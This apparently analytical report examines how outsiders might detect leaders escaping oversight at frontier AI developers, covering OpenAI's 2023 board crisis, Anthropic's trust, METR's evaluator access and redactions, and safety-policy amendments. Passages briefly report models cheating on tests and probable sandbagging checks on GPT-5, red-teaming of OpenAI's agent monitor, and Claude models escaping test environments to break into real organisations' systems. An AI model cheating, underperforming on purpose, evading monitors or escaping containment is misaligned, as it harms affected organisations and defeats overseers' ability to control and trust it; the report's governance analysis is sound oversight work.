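Ilya Sutskever, then chief scientist and a director, compiled about seventy pages of Slack messages to show why Altman and Greg Brockman should not run the company. According to Mowshowitz, Sutskever was so afraid of Altman that he sent them to other directors as disappearing messages. Farrow and Marantz found "an accumulation of alleged deceptions and manipulations", but no single damning document, in Sutskever's memos and similar notes by Dario Amodei, who had left to co-found Anthropic. Semafor's *New Yorker investigation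 raises questions over Sam Altman’s trustworthiness* (2026) also quotes that phrase.

On 17 November, four of the six directors voted to dismiss Altman, announcing that he had not been consistently candid with them. Nearly all of OpenAI's staff then threatened to leave, and Microsoft offered them jobs. Within five days the board agreed to take him back. Toner, McCauley and Sutskever left the board, Adam D'Angelo stayed, and Taylor and Summers joined him.

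Altman did not seem sure of winning. During the crisis he asked Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, whether things were going well or badly, and she replied "Sam this is very bad", according to Click2Houston (2026). Murati testified that he had sown distrust among executives, but also that she had worried about the company "completely blowing up". Someone could distrust Altman and still have wanted him back to end the crisis.

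One could see the staff as a check on a board that had made a drastic decision and barely explained it. Many employees also had shares they were about to sell. Whatever the employees' motives, the directors used their strongest power and could not make their decision last. In practice, a board can dismiss a chief executive only if the company would survive the dismissal, which depends on a credible successor, money that doesn't depend on the departing leader, and reasons the board can give to staff.

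When Altman became chief executive, he also privately promised Brockman and Sutskever that he would resign if both asked him to. Altman disputes how The New Yorker described this pact, and Brockman called it informal, but all three confirmed that it existed. The board was alarmed to learn of it later. The power to remove a leader is a poor check if his colleagues hold it and the directors don't know it exists.

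The new board hired the law firm WilmerHale to review Altman's dismissal. According to OpenAI's March 2024 summary, the firm found that the dismissal followed a breakdown in trust, not concerns about product safety, and that Altman's conduct did not require his removal. WilmerHale produced no written report. Altman told The New Yorker that he believed every director who joined after his return had received an oral briefing. A person with direct knowledge called this "an absolute, outright lie", and one director said the doubts could make another investigation necessary.

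Companies sometimes avoid written reports because opponents could obtain them in a lawsuit, and OpenAI had reason to expect lawsuits. Without a written report, later directors cannot read the evidence and have to rely on the memories of people who decided to keep Altman.

### The trial and the replies

After three weeks of testimony, a nine-person jury rejected Musk's claims in about two hours. According to Fortune (2026), it decided only that he had sued after the three-year time limit, and the judge agreed. The verdict is therefore not evidence of whether Altman misled the board. Musk's lawyer reserved the right to appeal.

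Altman denied trying to "steal a charity", said he found the accusation hard even to understand, and argued that OpenAI could not have raised enough money without a for-profit structure (Axios, *Altman and Musk put AI trust on trial*, 2026). He also testified that OpenAI's founders believed no single person should control AGI and had opposed Musk's attempt to control the for-profit (OPB, *OpenAI's Sam Altman takes the stand to fend off Elon Musk's accusations*, 2026). When Musk's lawyer asked Altman whether business associates had called him deceptive and a liar, he answered, "I have heard people say that" (Bloomberg Government, *Altman Testifies About ‘Hair-Raising’ OpenAI Chat With Musk*). A month earlier, in a blog post responding to the New Yorker article, he had admitted mistakes in the 2023 dispute, including avoiding conflict, according to AI Directory.

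The testimony is better evidence than anonymous quotations because witnesses spoke under oath and lawyers could question them. But most of them had a stake in the outcome, and the directors who lost their seats had reason to defend their decision. The testimony is most reliable where several witnesses agree about an event and OpenAI, in its reply, disputes only the event's importance, as with ChatGPT's launch.

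### What was visible from outside

Very little of this could have warned an outsider in time.

| Fact | When it happened | When outsiders could learn of it |
|---|---|---|
| Altman owned the startup fund | From 2021 | February 2024 |
| ChatGPT launched without notice to the board | November 2022 | May 2024 |
| Microsoft's release in India lacked a required review | Late 2022 | June 2024 |
| Three directors left and nobody replaced them | March to July 2023 | At the time |
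| Toner published a paper implying criticism of OpenAI | October 2023 | At the time, but not the dispute it caused |

The directors learned of ChatGPT's launch a year before the crisis, but by Hagey's account they did not hear about the startup fund until the summer of 2023. Outsiders had no warning from any of the first three facts. Sworn testimony about ChatGPT's launch came nearly three and a half years after it. Outsiders could see the departures four to eight months before the crisis, but at least two of the three directors who left had ordinary reasons to go. The vacancies also made Altman easier to dismiss, since four votes were a majority on a board of six but would not have been on a board of nine.

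The events fit the order suggested earlier, in which a board loses reliable information before it loses the power to remove leaders. But this is only one case, and people know about the bad briefings because the dismissal led to years of investigation. Other boards may have received equally poor briefings without any crisis.

### OpenAI's board now

OpenAI's foundation owns 26% of the company, but it controls the company through its right to appoint and remove the directors. OpenAI agreed to conditions with the attorneys general of California and Delaware that address some of the old board's problems. The chair of the Safety and Security Committee, Zico Kolter, cannot sit on the company's board, but he can attend its meetings and receive the same safety information as its directors. On safety and security questions, the company's directors must consider only the mission, not shareholders'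 profits. The foundation also had a year to ensure that at least two of its directors were not on the company's board.

These rights would have helped in 2022, but they entitle Kolter only to what the company's directors receive, so he has no right to information that management doesn't share with them. A right to request raw test results and speak to any member of staff would be stronger.

In September 2026, the foundation added Paul Christiano, a prominent alignment researcher, to its board and the safety committee. *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board* (Christiano, 2026) puts the risk of a catastrophic loss of control at 4% over the next year and 15% over three years, and says the industry, including OpenAI, was not on track to reduce that risk to an acceptable level. Leaders who wanted a compliant committee would be unlikely to welcome him, so his appointment is some evidence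 against capture. He can also judge technical results without management's help. He asked the public to judge OpenAI by "externally verifiable behavior and results", which is sensible because his presence alone doesn't show what the committee sees.

Outsiders still hear little from the committee. According to 凤凰网's *OpenAI宣布知名AI末日论者加入董事会 安全审查持续收紧* (2026), a Chinese news report, the committee has the final say on model releases, including Astra's a week before Christiano joined. But Kolter had not commented publicly on the recent agent escapes, and OpenAI did not answer questions about his position.

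The committee's access to staff was soon tested when the three safety researchers whom OpenAI dismissed in October wrote to it directly. In *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, Korbak, Wang and Balesni deny leaking to the press and warn that their dismissal has made former colleagues afraid to speak. Mikita Balesni had been working with other companies on keeping AI reasoning readable to humans and, according to the letter, discussed this work with board members and senior executives. The researchers had also heard rumours about a shared board-level memo, which nobody had raised with them.

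These accounts give only one side. Jasmine Wang acknowledges that she accidentally opened a sensitive email to an executive, and says she reported it within minutes. OpenAI may have had ordinary reasons for all three decisions. If talking to directors contributed to a dismissal, that would be much more worrying. The committee could find out by interviewing the three without management present and reading the company's file on each.

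### Anthropic's trust and founder control elsewhere

Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust can generally remove the directors it elects, according to Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026). The trustees have no authority over daily management or strategy (Popular AI, *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude*, 2026), so they depend on the directors they choose to notice problems and act.

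The trustees serve one-year terms and elect their own successors, which keeps the choice away from management. In October 2026 there were four of them, and a fifth seat was empty:

- Neil "Buddy" Shah, the chair, who runs the Clinton Health Access Initiative;
- Richard Fontaine, the head of a national security think tank;
- Ben Bernanke, a former chairman of the Federal Reserve;
- Christopher Stubbs, a Harvard physicist.

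Mowshowitz describes the trust as a good governance body but not an AI safety body. Its trustees may be able to spot a chief executive who evades directors, but they would need independent advice to tell whether a technical briefing had left out something important.

Before the listing, one of the trust's four seats on the board was empty. That left three directors chosen by the trust and three chosen by shareholders, and the chief executive, Dario Amodei, could break a tie, according to loops. He could therefore have won a vote that all the trust's directors opposed. There is no evidence that he did, and the trust could have prevented it by filling the seat. Observers should count how many days such a seat stays empty, because a vacancy can change who wins a vote.

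The choice of chair also matters, because a chair usually sets the board's agenda. Anthropic's chair, Daniela Amodei, is the company's president and the chief executive's sister. Directors who want to question management need a way to call a meeting or add an agenda item without her agreement.

The rules for overriding the trust have always somewhat favoured shareholders. According to *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2023), a supermajority of shareholders could amend the arrangement without the trustees' consent, and the size of that supermajority would increase over time. This power was a failsafe against trustees who misused theirs. The trustees could also agree amendments with the shareholders or, until the trust gained a majority of the board, with the directors.

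In the 2026 structure, employees get their own class of voting shares for a limited set of matters. If the founders need those votes to overrule the trust, as Mowshowitz believes, staff are a potential check on the founders. That check is weaker if employees fear for their jobs or if the vote isn't secret. Most of the founders also have to agree on how to vote their special share. If they don't, its votes are split in the same proportions as the public shareholders' votes, as Lichtenberg explains, so one founder would find it hard to take over alone.

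Mark Zuckerberg holds most of the votes at Meta, and Elon Musk holds most of the votes at SpaceX, which bought his AI company xAI in February 2026. Neither board can remove its leader against his wishes, though directors may still persuade, investigate or resign, and courts may still enforce their duties. One person has long controlled each company, an arrangement that Altman says OpenAI's founders rejected. A sudden change in either board would be weak evidence of capture because these boards already had so little power.

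### Who can say no

Rosenbacke and colleagues propose asking every developer three questions:

1. Which people in the organisation have the power to refuse, and who is accountable for an approval?
2. Which outsiders review the decision, and what powers do they have if they object?
3. What will the organisation do once AI develops new AI too quickly for people to review?

A useful answer must include a named person, a date, a number, and either a stop that somebody has used or tested under independent observation or an admission that nobody has. The researchers think the most informative number is how many decisions changed after a challenge. A count of stops is ambiguous because frequent stops could mean either watchful supervisors or careless work.

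OpenAI can partly answer the first question. Kolter chairs a committee that can halt a release, and he testified that it had twice requested a delay. The agreements with the attorneys general date from October 2025. It is less clear who is accountable for approving a release, how many other decisions the committee has changed, or whether it has ever stopped something Altman wanted to continue.

Rosenbacke and colleagues find that no leading developer has described anyone outside the company with the power to stop any of its actions. They want an outside supervisor with independent funding and a contractual power to halt certain actions. They accept that even strong powers are useless if nobody uses them. Switzerland's financial regulator worried about Credit Suisse for years but never used its strongest power before the bank collapsed in 2023.

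For the third question, they suggest publishing how long each model took to build and how long an independent team took to check it. This mainly measures safety, but it also affects the board. If checking takes three months and the company releases a new model every two, directors will vote before the results arrive, even if everyone is honest.

The proposal is a limited test for capture. Rosenbacke and colleagues drew it from 50 older mechanisms, including football referees and bank supervision, and accept that the theory behind it does not prove it would work at an AI developer. A captured company could also pass by naming an official, publishing a date and staging a harmless stop. The test is most useful when an insider can contradict the company's answers, or when a company that used to answer stops doing so.

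### An auditor who reports to the board

Internal audit gives directors a source of information other than the chief executive. *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (Gomez, Buick and colleagues, 2025) describes a chief auditor who reports directly to the board and has access to the company's records and staff. Listed companies and banks already have such auditors. At AI developers, outside assurance mostly covers particular model tests and security certificates, and the paper cites little evidence that it covers the company's governance.

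An auditor could examine the models, the systems around them, or the company's governance. Model audits give the most direct evidence of danger, but they need scarce experts, can delay releases and quickly go out of date. Governance audits cost less, stay valid for longer and are the most relevant to capture, because they examine who can override a decision, whether warnings reach the board, and whether release rules work in practice. For example, an auditor could trace ten serious test results from the engineers who found them to the papers the directors received, and note what changed along the way.

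Major models have appeared roughly every 110 days, so an annual audit would miss about three releases between visits. Gomez and colleagues therefore also consider quarterly, rapid and continuous reviews. An in-house audit team is less likely to expose secrets than an outside firm, but it is also less independent. They suggest that an internal chief auditor working with outside specialists may combine some of the advantages of both.

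The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI already asks companies that sign it to make someone responsible for this kind of assurance and to report the results to the board or an equivalent body, but it lets the company choose who does the work. That is better than nothing, but a chief executive who chooses the auditor, sets the budget and reads the report first could turn it into another filtered briefing. Gomez and colleagues acknowledge earlier warnings that independence would be hard to preserve in fast-moving, founder-led companies. An audit also cannot help once the board has been captured, because the directors who receive its findings will not act on them.

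### Things to check

| Arrangement | Evidence that it works | Warning sign |
|---|---|---|
| Written information rights | Directors get raw results and incident reports by a fixed deadline | Management narrows the right or refuses a request |
| Appointment and removal | People outside management choose directors and fill vacancies quickly | Seats stay empty, or the chief executive proposes every candidate |
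| Private sessions with safety staff | Regular meetings without executives, at which staff have disagreed with management | Executives start attending, or staff who spoke lose their jobs |
| Internal audit | The board appoints the auditor, sets the budget and gets the full report | The chief executive edits reports or replaces the auditor |
| A power to stop | Somebody has used it against management's wishes, or tested it before independent witnesses | The company proceeds while an objection is unresolved |

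Losing one of these arrangements is stronger evidence of capture than never having had it. A reasonable rough likelihood ratio is about 1.2 for a single late briefing and perhaps 3 for a false statement to directors about a safety approval. It would be 10 or more if management knowingly refused a written request for test results and then removed the director who had asked, because a company that had not been captured would have very little reason to do both.

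## The scope of external testing

An external evaluator can tell directors, regulators and the public things that management has not told them, but only about what the developer lets the evaluator examine. A developer can narrow that access without ending it, and outsiders may not notice.

The first widely reported example came in April 2025, when the Financial Times wrote that OpenAI was giving its staff and outside groups only days to test new models for dangerous capabilities. Testers had spent months on GPT-4, and one said that some of its dangers emerged only after two months. OpenAI replied that it had made testing more efficient, partly by automating it. Both accounts could be true, so the number of days alone doesn't show whether the testing got worse.

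### Seven parts of access

A developer can widen one part of an evaluator's access while narrowing another, so observers should record each part separately.

| Part of access | What a cut can hide |
|---|---|
| Version of the model | Abilities the model gained after the evaluator tested an earlier version |
| Days of testing | Abilities that skilled testers need weeks to draw out |
| Testing with safeguards switched off | What the model would do for an insider who can switch them off |
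| Internal use and training records | Unreleased models, who uses them, and goals that someone trained into them |
| Freedom to publish | Findings the developer dislikes |
| Control of redactions | The evidence behind a published conclusion |
| Who pays | Pressure on the evaluator to soften its findings |

Evaluators have had some of the less obvious kinds of access. OpenAI said in September 2025 that it had let the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, test models with some guardrails removed and read the reasoning of the system that watches for misuse. Before GPT-5's release, METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, that tests frontier models, used AI to review the model's reasoning. According to METR's *Progress Report* (2025), the review caught many cases of cheating and helped establish that the model was probably not underperforming on purpose. This would have been much harder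 for a tester who saw only GPT-5's final answers. OpenAI also answered a checklist of questions about whether the results could be misleading, although METR had to rely on those answers.

METR seems to be free to publish its findings. In May 2026, it published a review (METR, 2026) of Anthropic's February risk report, in which Anthropic argued that there was very little risk of a catastrophe from its models automating research. METR agreed, but only because of evidence that emerged later, and called the report's own evidence inadequate. Among other problems, Anthropic had counted a missing survey response as a "no".

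Counting redactions can be misleading, because a developer can leave evidence out of a report entirely instead of redacting it. METR noted that the February report contained no specific redactions for it to comment on, but relied heavily on internal tests and a staff survey that the public could not see.

### Google's Deep Think update

On 12 February 2026, Google updated Deep Think, a reasoning mode for its Gemini 3 model. The updated mode scored 84.6% on ARC-AGI-2, a test of symbolic reasoning, compared with 31.1% for Gemini 3 Pro. Google promises in its safety framework to run a new evaluation when an update materially improves performance. The Midas Project, a watchdog that tracks AI companies' safety policies, asked whether Google had published one. Gallagher describes two answers in *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*. A spokesperson first said that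 Deep Think ran on Gemini 3 Pro, so the existing evaluations applied. Google later added that it had run additional evaluations, and that these confirmed the model was safe to launch.

A week after the update, Google released Gemini 3.1 Pro with its own safety documentation. Gallagher infers that Deep Think had been running on the new model since the update. If so, people used an unannounced frontier model for seven days while Google pointed to an evaluation of its predecessor.

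The inference is plausible but not certain, because a model can score much higher when it has longer to reason. Google may also have tested the update properly in private, which would have protected users but left outsiders with nothing to check. The case is very weak evidence of capture, since a hurried product launch explains it just as well. It mainly shows that observers should ask exactly which version an evaluator tested.

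### What METR saw at Anthropic

METR began its most detailed look inside a developer on 12 August 2026, investigating how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. The work lasted eleven weeks and took the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR interviewed about 15 employees and reviewed data on staffing and on how employees used AI. It also saw training metrics, the compute used for different kinds of training, test scores for unreleased models, and forecasts for a future model, according to a METR passage quoted in Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026).

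This was more than METR had expected, though Anthropic could decline individual requests. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that METR worked from records and interviews, and neither asked for nor received access to the unreleased models.

METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR would not have been surprised by a speedup of around 1.3 or 3 times, and its team was not unanimous. The main public evidence is Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. Since October 2025, Anthropic's scores had risen at 1.9 times their earlier rate, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable assumptions gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9. The estimate fell to 1.4 when METR included other companies' models,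 perhaps because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low or because its models are less tuned to benchmarks.

METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the acceleration. It guessed, with a lot of uncertainty, that AI was responsible for about 80% of the acceleration.

Access to internal data strengthened this result. Mowshowitz points out that someone who saw only the public models could argue that Anthropic had made one large jump and then continued at its old pace. The scores of unreleased models make that argument much harder to believe.

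METR also learned when each model became available to most of Anthropic's staff. Brinsa considers this one of the most useful facts in the assessment, and it could also help detect capture. Before a model is released, insiders have capabilities that nobody else has. If only a few executives could use a model during that time, the date on which most staff got access would help reveal this.

Records were also more reliable than employees' impressions. In informal Slack polls, employees estimated on average that the best internal model made them about 12 times faster at their own work. METR treated this as very loose evidence and estimated a speedup of only about two times for the company as a whole.

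### What Anthropic removed

Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information, but METR could disclose that Anthropic had done so and say whether the missing material mattered. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic redacted "a majority of the evidence we found most informative". Bot Mutiny lists key intermediate measures, estimates of algorithmic progress, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts among the redacted material.

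Anthropic said it was removing confidential information that could help other developers move faster. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder who oversees the company's safety policy, accepted that this made METR's work harder to check. A committee of British MPs then wrote to Anthropic about the redactions. On 4 December, White, the company's head for the UK and Ireland, refused to give the committee the full report and called the loss of verification "a trade-off, and one that we continue to assess" (White, 2026).

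The stated reason for withholding the evidence is credible. A description of what speeds up AI research would be valuable to competitors, and publishing it could make a dangerous race worse. But legislators could receive it confidentially, so the risk of helping competitors is a weaker reason to withhold it from them than from the public. Mowshowitz thinks the US Congress should subpoena the evidence.

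Earlier redactions had mattered less. Lucas Sato of METR said that the redactions in its GPT-5 report, which included details of the checklist and longer extracts of the model's reasoning, did not affect the report's conclusions. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, which covered Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, stated that, except where noted, no additional redacted information was important to its conclusions. The difference doesn't prove that Anthropic became more secretive, because the November assessment covered more commercially sensitive matters.

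Anthropic also narrowed the investigation midway through by dropping a planned check of how it divided its compute between safety and capabilities. METR had not yet reached any conclusion, so no outside party has checked Anthropic's estimate that safety accounts for 6% of its research compute.

METR took no payment from Anthropic but received free tokens, the units in which developers charge for model use. It had raised about $71 million in commitments in the six months to August 2026, and it probably depends on developers more for access than for money. METR acknowledged that criticising redactions could affect its future access to companies. Job offers can also create conflicts of interest. One member of the team received an offer from Anthropic and declined it, and a colleague without that conflict reviewed the person's work.

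### The August risk report

METR also compared the public and private versions of Anthropic's August 2026 risk report. The public version stated that AI was making research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". According to Brinsa, the private version gave a central estimate just below two, which Anthropic thought was more likely too high than too low, though it said the true figure might plausibly exceed two. METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of the leading indicators in the private version and suggested that "roughly two" would have told readers more.

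The difference matters because a factor of two is a threshold in Anthropic's safety policy. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the models of 15 July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but judged it plausible that they had already crossed the early-warning threshold. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) concluded from METR's published assessment that Anthropic had crossed it. She works at METR but did not take part in the project or see the redacted evidence. According to Cotra, Anthropic said in its stock-market filing in early November that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. In an amended filing on 10 November, it said it had met the threshold, based on what it expected from future models.

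Anthropic's public wording in August was consistent with its central estimate, but it left out the doubt that readers most needed to know about. Companies often describe borderline results this way, so the omission is weak evidence of capture. It would be more informative to know which version Anthropic's directors and trustees received. If they read the private version, the company was less candid with the public than with its own board. If they read only the public one, management withheld a relevant doubt from the people supposed to check it.

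### Scoring the episode both ways

A likelihood ratio below 1 means that a fact is less likely if capture is under way, so it lowers the odds. The ratios here are rough judgements:

| What happened | Why it matters | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|
| METR saw sensitive internal data and published findings that contradicted Anthropic's public report | Leaders trying to escape their checks would have good reason to avoid this | 0.7 |
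| Anthropic redacted most of the best evidence | Trade secrets are a common and credible reason | 1.1 |
| Anthropic dropped the compute check | It would have tested whether oversight teams get the resources the company reports | 1.3 |
| The public report left out a doubt that appeared in the private one | Companies often do this with borderline results | 1.1 |

The ratios multiply to about 1.1, so an observer who initially put the probability of capture at 2% would still put it at about 2%. If Anthropic redacted the evidence and dropped the check for the same reason, the two actions should count as one sign, and the product would be closer to 1.

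The separate entries are more useful than the total. More people outside Anthropic now know what is happening inside it, but the public has to trust those people more than before. If Anthropic later reduced METR's access while continuing to redact heavily, an observer who had recorded only "no change" in 2026 would have no record of the access METR had lost.

### Promises of employee-level access

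In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed the company to giving outside evaluators permanent, employee-level access. Sam Altman committed OpenAI to the same step, according to Rosenbacke and colleagues.

Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (15 October 2026) that a METR team had begun to receive "employee-like access". The company was also working with the biosecurity organisation SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture, and was in early talks with others, including Hugging Face. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) cites Hugging Face's policy chief, Irene Solaiman, as saying that evaluators' expertise and repeatable tests matter as well as access.

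*Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників* (Сизов, 2026), a Ukrainian news report, describes the terms. The six METR employees have company laptops, office space and roughly the same internal tools as Anthropic's own risk teams. Anthropic cannot veto what they publish and can require redactions only in narrow categories agreed in advance, such as customer data, legally privileged material and details of model architecture. METR can say publicly whether it thinks a redaction was justified.

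These terms are better than those of the November assessment, under which Anthropic could redact anything non-public. But they might still have allowed Anthropic to withhold the evidence missing from that assessment. Anthropic describes compute and training information as commercially sensitive, and how much it can redact depends largely on how broadly it reads the agreed categories. The first reports from the six evaluators should show whether the public will learn more.

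An employee of METR and an employee of Redwood Research, an AI safety group, spent three weeks attacking the system that monitors OpenAI's internal AI agents. They published several new vulnerabilities in October 2026. OpenAI said it had fixed those that affected live systems, but METR had not verified this, according to Bot Mutiny. The exercise covered the system as it stood on or before 21 July, so it doesn't show that OpenAI has kept its September promise. In March, METR had published the results of a similar three-week exercise at Anthropic.

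A three-week visit can be very useful, but the developer decides whether there will be another. Permanent access is valuable because evaluators should still have it after they publish something the developer's leaders dislike. Anthropic's arrangement was seven weeks old in early December, too new to show whether access would continue in that situation.

### Security, speed and automation

**Outside testing creates security risks.** METR (2026) disclosed two incidents. In March 2026, attackers stole a key that gave access to public models and used up a lot of credit. In May, attackers probed its systems and tried but failed to reach internal data. METR believes they obtained nothing sensitive. The models under test can also breach security. Rosenbacke and colleagues describe four incidents in which Anthropic's Claude models reached the internet from an outside evaluator's test environment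 and broke into real organisations' systems.

A developer could reasonably cite security when refusing to send an unreleased model to an evaluator. Security is a weaker reason for refusing to let evaluators use the model in the developer's offices, on its laptops. If a developer cites security, observers should check whether it has offered this on-site access.

Faster release cycles can shorten external tests even when the developer has no wish to hide the results. In that case, internal testers should have lost a similar share of their time, and the developer should be willing to give outsiders earlier versions of the model. A cut from three weeks to three days for outsiders would be more suspicious if internal testers still had three weeks.

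Automation can make a short test as good as a long one, and the AI review of GPT-5's reasoning shows that automation can find things people might miss. To check whether automation explains a shorter test, an evaluator could run the old and new methods on the same model and compare what they find. It would also help to ask whether the evaluator agreed to the shorter test. Automated tests cannot replace interviews with staff, so automation does not explain why a developer would stop allowing those interviews.

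These explanations are common enough that a shorter test should have a likelihood ratio of about 1.1. The suspicious explanation is stronger when the cuts are selective, for example if a developer removes only the evaluator who had criticised it or refuses only requests about internal use. Timing also matters, especially if the cuts come soon after an unwelcome report.

### Testing who controls the company

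Most external testing reveals very little about capture because it examines what a model can do. A model that could help design a weapon would get the same test result whether the board was in full control or the chief executive was ignoring the board. METR's work at Anthropic went much further, but it mainly examined how fast research was moving rather than who could stop it.

To say anything useful about control, evaluators would need to see:

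- who can use the strongest internal models, and since when;
- whether any executives or teams are exempt from monitoring;
- who approved changes to a model's training, and whether anyone outside that group reviewed them;
- whether the board received the same findings as the evaluators.

The first two would help detect exclusive access, and the third could reveal an attempt to plant a secret loyalty. None of them requires publishing trade secrets. An evaluator could report that two executives had used a model without monitoring for six weeks, for example, without revealing how the model worked.

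If evaluators lost access to records of executives' model use, that would be a much stronger sign of capture than if they lost days of testing. A likelihood ratio of about 3 would be reasonable if the developer had granted this access and then withdrew it without a convincing reason. The ratio might be 10 if the evaluators had just told the board about unmonitored use and management ended their contract before the directors could question them.

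## Changes to charters and safety policies

Outsiders can check a developer's written rules more easily than its briefings or budgets, because they can compare the old and new text line by line. Developers often rewrite these rules, usually for reasons unrelated to capture, so an observer needs a way to identify the few changes that free leaders from someone else's control.

### How strongly each document binds

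The documents below run roughly from the strongest to the weakest.

| Document | Who usually has to agree to a change | What can happen if leaders break it |
|---|---|---|
| Certificate of incorporation | Directors and shareholders, sometimes including a special class of shares | A court can reverse what they did |
| Trust agreement | Trustees or a large majority of shareholders | The parties can go to court, but outsiders may never see the text |
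| Agreement with a regulator | The regulator | The regulator can sue |
| Safety framework | The board, or management alone | Mostly criticism, unless a law requires the company to follow it |
| Mission statement | Whoever writes it | Nothing, unless a stronger document repeats it |

### Scoring an amendment

Five questions cover most of what matters:

1. What exactly did the old text require, and did it already contain exceptions?
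2. Does the change remove a duty, a threshold, a publication, or somebody's power to decide?
3. Was the old rule about to constrain the company, or had the company just broken it?
4. Did the company announce the change and explain it?
5. Who had to consent, and could they have refused?

An observer can turn the answers into a rough likelihood ratio. The starting value depends on what the change removes:

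- 1 if it removes nothing that bound anyone;
- 1.1 if it removes a duty, threshold or publication about the company's models;
- 1.2 if it narrows somebody's power to learn of, challenge or stop a decision;
- 2 if it removes that power altogether;
- 0.8 if it gives somebody more of that power.

A change that removes something counts 1.2 times as much if the old rule was about to apply, and 1.2 times as much if the company gave no notice or no reason. It counts 1.5 times as much if nobody independent of management had to agree, and 1.5 times as much if the document is one of the first three in the table. If several conditions hold, their factors are multiplied together. These numbers are judgements, meant mainly to make observers treat every company alike. Several edits in one new version count as one sign.

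For example, suppose a chief executive replaces the trustees who would have objected, then quietly amends the trust agreement to take over the trustees' right to choose directors, just before a seat falls vacant. The score is 2 × 1.2 × 1.2 × 1.5 × 1.5, or about 6.5, which would raise a 2% chance of capture to about 12%.

### Anthropic drops its promise to pause

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) publicly committed the company not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without adequate safeguards, and to pause if those safeguards were not ready. Version 3.0, in force from 24 February 2026, dropped that commitment. According to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the research group GovAI, Anthropic did not lower any existing protection. But it turned some future safeguards, such as security strong enough to resist the most capable states, into recommendations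 for the whole industry.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) still promises delays in two situations. One is when Anthropic has clear evidence that no competitor will soon match one of its highly capable models. The other is when it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can show that catastrophic risk is contained, but Anthropic cannot yet do the same. Anthropic itself judges whether either situation has arisen.

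The old promise already had an exception under which Anthropic might lower its required safeguards if competitors lacked equivalent ones, according to a clause quoted in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025). Anthropic would then have had to acknowledge the overall risk and press the US government to regulate.

Holden Karnofsky, the former OpenAI director, helped design the original policy and later argued for replacing it while at Anthropic. According to Gallagher, he said the old rules created "an enormous amount of pressure to declare our systems lack relevant capabilities", because admitting to a dangerous capability could force a ruinous slowdown. He did not think Anthropic had made unreasonable judgements under that pressure. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, told Time that unilateral commitments made little sense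 "if competitors are blazing ahead", as quoted in PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*.

Critics replied that a promise that lapses under competition was never worth much. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Mowshowitz (TheZvi) treated the change as a question of trust and asked how far Anthropic broke its word. Karnofsky, in his post *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, accepted that people had easily got the impression that Anthropic was making commitments it could not back out of, and that the company was responsible for that impression. A commenter answered that Anthropic employees had told him more than a dozen times that the policy did bind the company.

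The timing was uncomfortable because the old rules were getting closer to applying. Two weeks before the change, Anthropic (2026) announced that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed a threshold for automating AI research, but that it was becoming harder to rule this out with confidence. However, Anthropic published its reasons for the change, and its rules require the board to approve changes after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust. The score is 1.1 × 1.2, or about 1.3. The change is serious for safety, but the same people can still overrule the chief executive.

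Anthropic had also published a separate document, the Frontier Compliance Framework, just before California's AI safety law, SB 53, took effect. Gallagher describes it as much thinner than the main policy, with risk tiers but no binding safeguards for them. By her account, Anthropic's detailed promises were voluntary, so it could drop the pause without amending its vaguer legal commitments. In May, OpenAI (2026) published its own document for legal compliance and said its older framework was still the foundation of its approach. Before judging an amendment, observers should find out which of a company's documents the law applies to.

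### Smaller edits about who decides

Some less prominent edits are more relevant to capture. In April 2026, version 3.2 of Anthropic's policy let the trust request external reviews of risk reports and approve the reviewers, and it required regular briefings for the trustees. Leaders trying to escape the trust's oversight would have had little reason to agree to this, so the change scores 0.8.

Version 3.4 took effect on 8 July. Until then, all staff with regular clearance were supposed to receive unredacted risk reports. Now Anthropic must share the unredacted reports with at least 200 employees, and everyone else with regular clearance gets a minimally redacted version. Anthropic cited the sensitivity of some information and the company's growth. In the same update, it promised to disclose every redaction in its public reports. Two hundred readers are still a lot of potential witnesses,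 but the change reduced what staff can learn and came shortly before the August report, so it scores 1.2 × 1.2, or about 1.4, slightly more than abandoning the pause.

Google DeepMind made a similar edit to its framework. Version 2.0 named three internal councils that might review safety decisions, while version 3.0 refers only to an "appropriate governance function". Stelling and colleagues found no clear justification for this and several other changes, though they accept that a company can simplify a public document without changing what it does internally. The councils may still be doing the same work, but Google could now abolish one without breaking any stated rule. This edit also scores about 1.4.

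For AI that could automate research, Anthropic's current policy recommends that the industry adopt controls that would stop even a chief executive from getting around the rules on internal use of models. The policy does not commit Anthropic to adopting them. Still, the recommendation addresses exclusive access and secret loyalties more directly than most published rules, and removing it would be a worse sign than another change to a testing threshold.

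### An ambiguous rule and a broken limit

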